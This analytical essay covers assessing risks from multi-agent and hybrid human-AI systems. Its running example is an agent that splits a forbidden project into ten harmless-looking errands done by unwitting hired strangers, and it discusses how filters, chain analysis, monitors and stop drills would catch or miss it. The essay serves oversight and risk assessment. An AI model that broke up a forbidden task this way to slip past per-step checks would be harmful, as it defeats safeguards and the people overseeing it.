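Suppose a user wants to carry out a project that the law and the developer's rules both forbid. An agent splits it into ten errands and hires a different stranger for each. Every errand is legal and unremarkable, and no worker learns about the other nine. The table compares three ways of trying to detect the project.

| Method | What it would detect | What it would miss |
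|---|---|---|
| Test of the model | Whether the model will plan the project when testers ask openly, and how good its plan is | A plan that reaches the model in pieces, or that another model made; anything the ten strangers add |
| Filter on each errand | An errand that looks suspicious by itself | Errands that are harmful only in combination |
| Examination of the whole chain | Links between the errands, such as a common payer or place, and what the results add up to | Steps missing from the records, such as a job posted on another site or a last step that the user does himself |

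Some invented figures show how much the methods might differ. Suppose people use agents for a million projects of ten errands each, and 100 of the projects are forbidden. The filter flags 3% of the errands in forbidden projects and 2% of those in ordinary ones. If it judges each errand independently, the chance that it flags at least one errand in a forbidden project is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

It would catch about 26 of the 100 forbidden projects, but it would also flag about 18% of the ordinary ones, or 183,000.

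Examining the whole chain might catch 80 of the forbidden projects and wrongly flag 1% of the ordinary ones. That is far better, but it still produces about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 flagged projects would be forbidden. A flag could justify only a closer look, and the people reviewing about 10,000 projects would need the time and information that Cigna's doctors reportedly lacked.

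Linking errands to find forbidden projects also intrudes on users' privacy. To find 80 such projects, someone has to link the errands in nearly a million innocent ones, much like the mass surveillance that Amodei opposed. A marketplace could intrude less by linking only jobs from the same account or payment card, but it would then miss users who spread their errands over several accounts.

Testers can also include part of the chain in a test of the model. They could give the model a budget and a simulated marketplace, with actors playing the ten strangers, and see whether it hires people for a project it would refuse to carry out alone. This test would still take place before release, but it would measure what the model can do with other people's help.

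### Questions about the whole system

The errands suggest five questions to ask about any hybrid system, and common performance measures don't answer most of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several such measures for groups of agents, including the share of tasks completed, the time taken, the cost, and whether the agents' work overlaps or leaves gaps. The forbidden project could score perfectly on all of these if the agents did its ten errands quickly and cheaply without repeating any work.

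**Who can stop the system, and how fast?** Suppose the operator discovers the project when four of the strangers are already on their way. Switching off the agent prevents new errands but doesn't call the four people back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a monitoring agent that reads all messages between agents and can halt the system, but the monitoring agent could do little about a courier who has put his phone away. Zhu and Cai warn that a takeover button does not prove that a person has effective control. An organisation can run a drill to measure the time between the order to stop and the moment the last worker stops.

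The refusal test shows what happens when one person refuses. To test a whole system, an assessor could have actors refuse at different steps and record whether the work stops, whether someone with authority hears the reason, and whether the agent hires a replacement. No standard measure exists, but the share of refusals that reach someone able to stop the project would be a reasonable start.

**Who sees the whole purpose?** There is no established measure of this either. An assessor could ask everyone involved what the work is for and compare their answers with the plan. In the errand example, none of the ten strangers would know. Low awareness isn't always dangerous, since few people in a large hospital know every purpose their work serves. It is more worrying if nobody who knows the purpose has any reason to object to it.

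**How much do others depend on it?** Bank regulators have a measure that could serve as a model. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores large banks on their size, their connections to other institutions, how hard they would be to replace, their complexity and their activity across borders. Banks with high scores must hold more capital. Hybrid systems have no equivalent, but an assessor could estimate how many people would lose an essential service if a system stopped for a day or a month. Systems that many people depend on, such as software that pays half a country's pensions, are hard to switch off. Such dependence would also help make gradual disempowerment hard to reverse.

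**Would removing the people change the system's behaviour?** This is the removal test. Some developers of multi-agent systems partly measure this for each agent by comparing the result with what would have happened without it. An insurer could measure its doctor's contribution the same way, but the sample should include planted errors and emergencies, since she could score zero on ordinary claims alone.

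For risks that arise from complicated interactions, Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an existing engineering method for examining people and machines together. STPA, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed with her colleagues, begins with a diagram of who or what controls each part of a process. The analyst then considers how each instruction could cause harm if it is missing, is given when it shouldn't be, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. For the insurer's doctor, this would cover both approving a wrong refusal and leaving an urgent claim in the queue. STPA identifies ways a system can fail, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are.

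### Sorting risks and finding who can act

Chin classifies catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, two of which are especially useful for hybrid systems. "Entity" is whether a risk comes from people, AI or a combination. "Polarity" is whether the harm comes from a single agent or from interactions that cannot be traced to any one agent. For example, the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon comes from a person and involves one agent.

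The errand project comes from a combination of people and AI, but its polarity (single-agent or multi-agent) is less obvious. Although eleven participants carry it out, a single agent made the plan, so an investigator could trace the harm to that agent. Critch's production web, which no single company causes, belongs in the multi-agent category. The difference affects the remedy, because stopping the planning agent would end the errand project, while the production web would need rules that apply to every company.

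Chin suggests frameworks for human-AI collaboration to address risks from people and AI combined. These could help the insurer's doctor, but not ten strangers who don't know what they are collaborating on. Chin's suggestions for multi-agent risks, which include mapping how agents interact, would be more useful in the strangers' case.

Even a good map of a system is of little use if nobody on it can act. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, address this problem in a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government and published in August. They sort systems into three tiers by how much common governance the agents share:

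| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | The insurer's agents pass a claim between them |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules | The insurer's agent requests a scan from a hospital's agent on a shared platform |
| Open environment | No central authority | The insurer's agent deals with unknown agents on the internet |

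In the first tier, the insurer can change or stop any of the agents. In the second, it can stop its own agent but needs the hospital's cooperation to correct the hospital's agent. In an open environment, it depends heavily on public infrastructure and on what others do. An insurer that tests its system in the first tier and later connects it to outside agents therefore needs a new assessment, even if it hasn't changed its own software.

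Reid and colleagues focus on interactions between agents and don't examine cases where a person breaks agreed rules. Their framework therefore only partly covers the errand project, which involves hired people and a user who breaks the rules. Their question of who can act still applies. The marketplace can remove the listings, the payment company can freeze the money and the developer can suspend the user's account, but perhaps none of them knows enough to do so.

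### How experts rank the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts from 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included risk specialists from large companies, staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes, and academics.

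The experts considered 24 risks, including multi-agent risks. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments continued as usual, and again assuming that they took practical and affordable precautions.

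Experts did not rank multi-agent risks among the five most severe risks or the five they most often named as a top concern. They gave multi-agent risks a 5–10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if precautions were taken. They rated dangerous capabilities, such as skill at designing weapons, the most severe, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments continued as usual.

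The five most severe risks also included competition between developers and the concentration of power, which are problems of how companies and states interact. The ranking therefore seems to only partly support people who want to concentrate on dangerous models. The top five severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little.

Multi-agent risks may also be hard to rank against other risks. One expert described them as "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". For instance, if agents work together on a cyberattack, an expert could count the harm under cyberattacks, which would make multi-agent risks look less serious than they are. Another expert worried more about many AI systems coordinating than about the sudden rise of the first very capable system.

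Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists may not be good forecasters. They also suspect that sudden disasters were easier to picture on their scale than slow social changes. For that reason, and because the study only covers the period to 2030, it provides little information about harms that build up over decades.

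### Objections and replies

System-level warnings can be hard to prove wrong, because if nothing bad happens, the assessor can say that the dangerous combination hasn't occurred yet. Some of the work deserves this criticism. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) counts people and organisations as agents too, which suits hybrid systems, but its scenarios are constructed, so they can only show that a failure is conceivable. In one, trading agents on an electricity grid follow one another and make prices swing. In another, agents in a welfare system end up scoring people implicitly.

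An assessor can answer this objection by making predictions that could turn out to be false. Before a drill, she might write down that if the doctors stop approving letters, the insurer's software will find another way to send them within a day. If the letters are still waiting a week later, she was wrong. The experiments on groups of agents also met this standard, since the harmful behaviour might not have appeared. The objection remains strong against claims of gradual disempowerment, which even a decade of rising wages would not disprove.

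Another objection is that nobody owns the whole system, so nobody can assess it or act on the result. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes this gap in current rules. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their risks, but it doesn't specify how to do this when several providers are involved and an agent, while working, picks other agents that weren't part of the original assessment. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard for assessing AI's impact, doesn't provide a method either.

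Other industries have partly solved this problem. When a plane crashes, public investigators can examine the airline, the manufacturer and air traffic control, although none of these owns the whole system. The investigation of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe covered the driver, the software and the company's management. But these investigations begin after the harm. Preventing the errand project would require the marketplace, the payment company and the developer to share warnings in time, and governments would probably have to specify when they must share them and what information they may not share.

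The most serious practical objection is that assessing whole systems could draw attention away from dangerous models. Few people have the skills for either kind of assessment, and Hammond and colleagues attribute the neglect of multi-agent risks partly to the many unsolved problems with single agents. Assessing systems could also take unlimited effort, since ten components can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, even ignoring the order in which they act. By contrast, a safeguard in a widely used model protects every system that uses the model.

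These are good reasons to keep testing models first, and to save full system assessments for systems that can spend money, hire people or cause serious harm if they stop working. Developers can also pay to test their models, while the companies that use them pay to test the systems they build. But a company should not be able to skip the tests of a dangerous model just because it has careful staff and good procedures, since those safeguards would no longer apply if someone stole the model.
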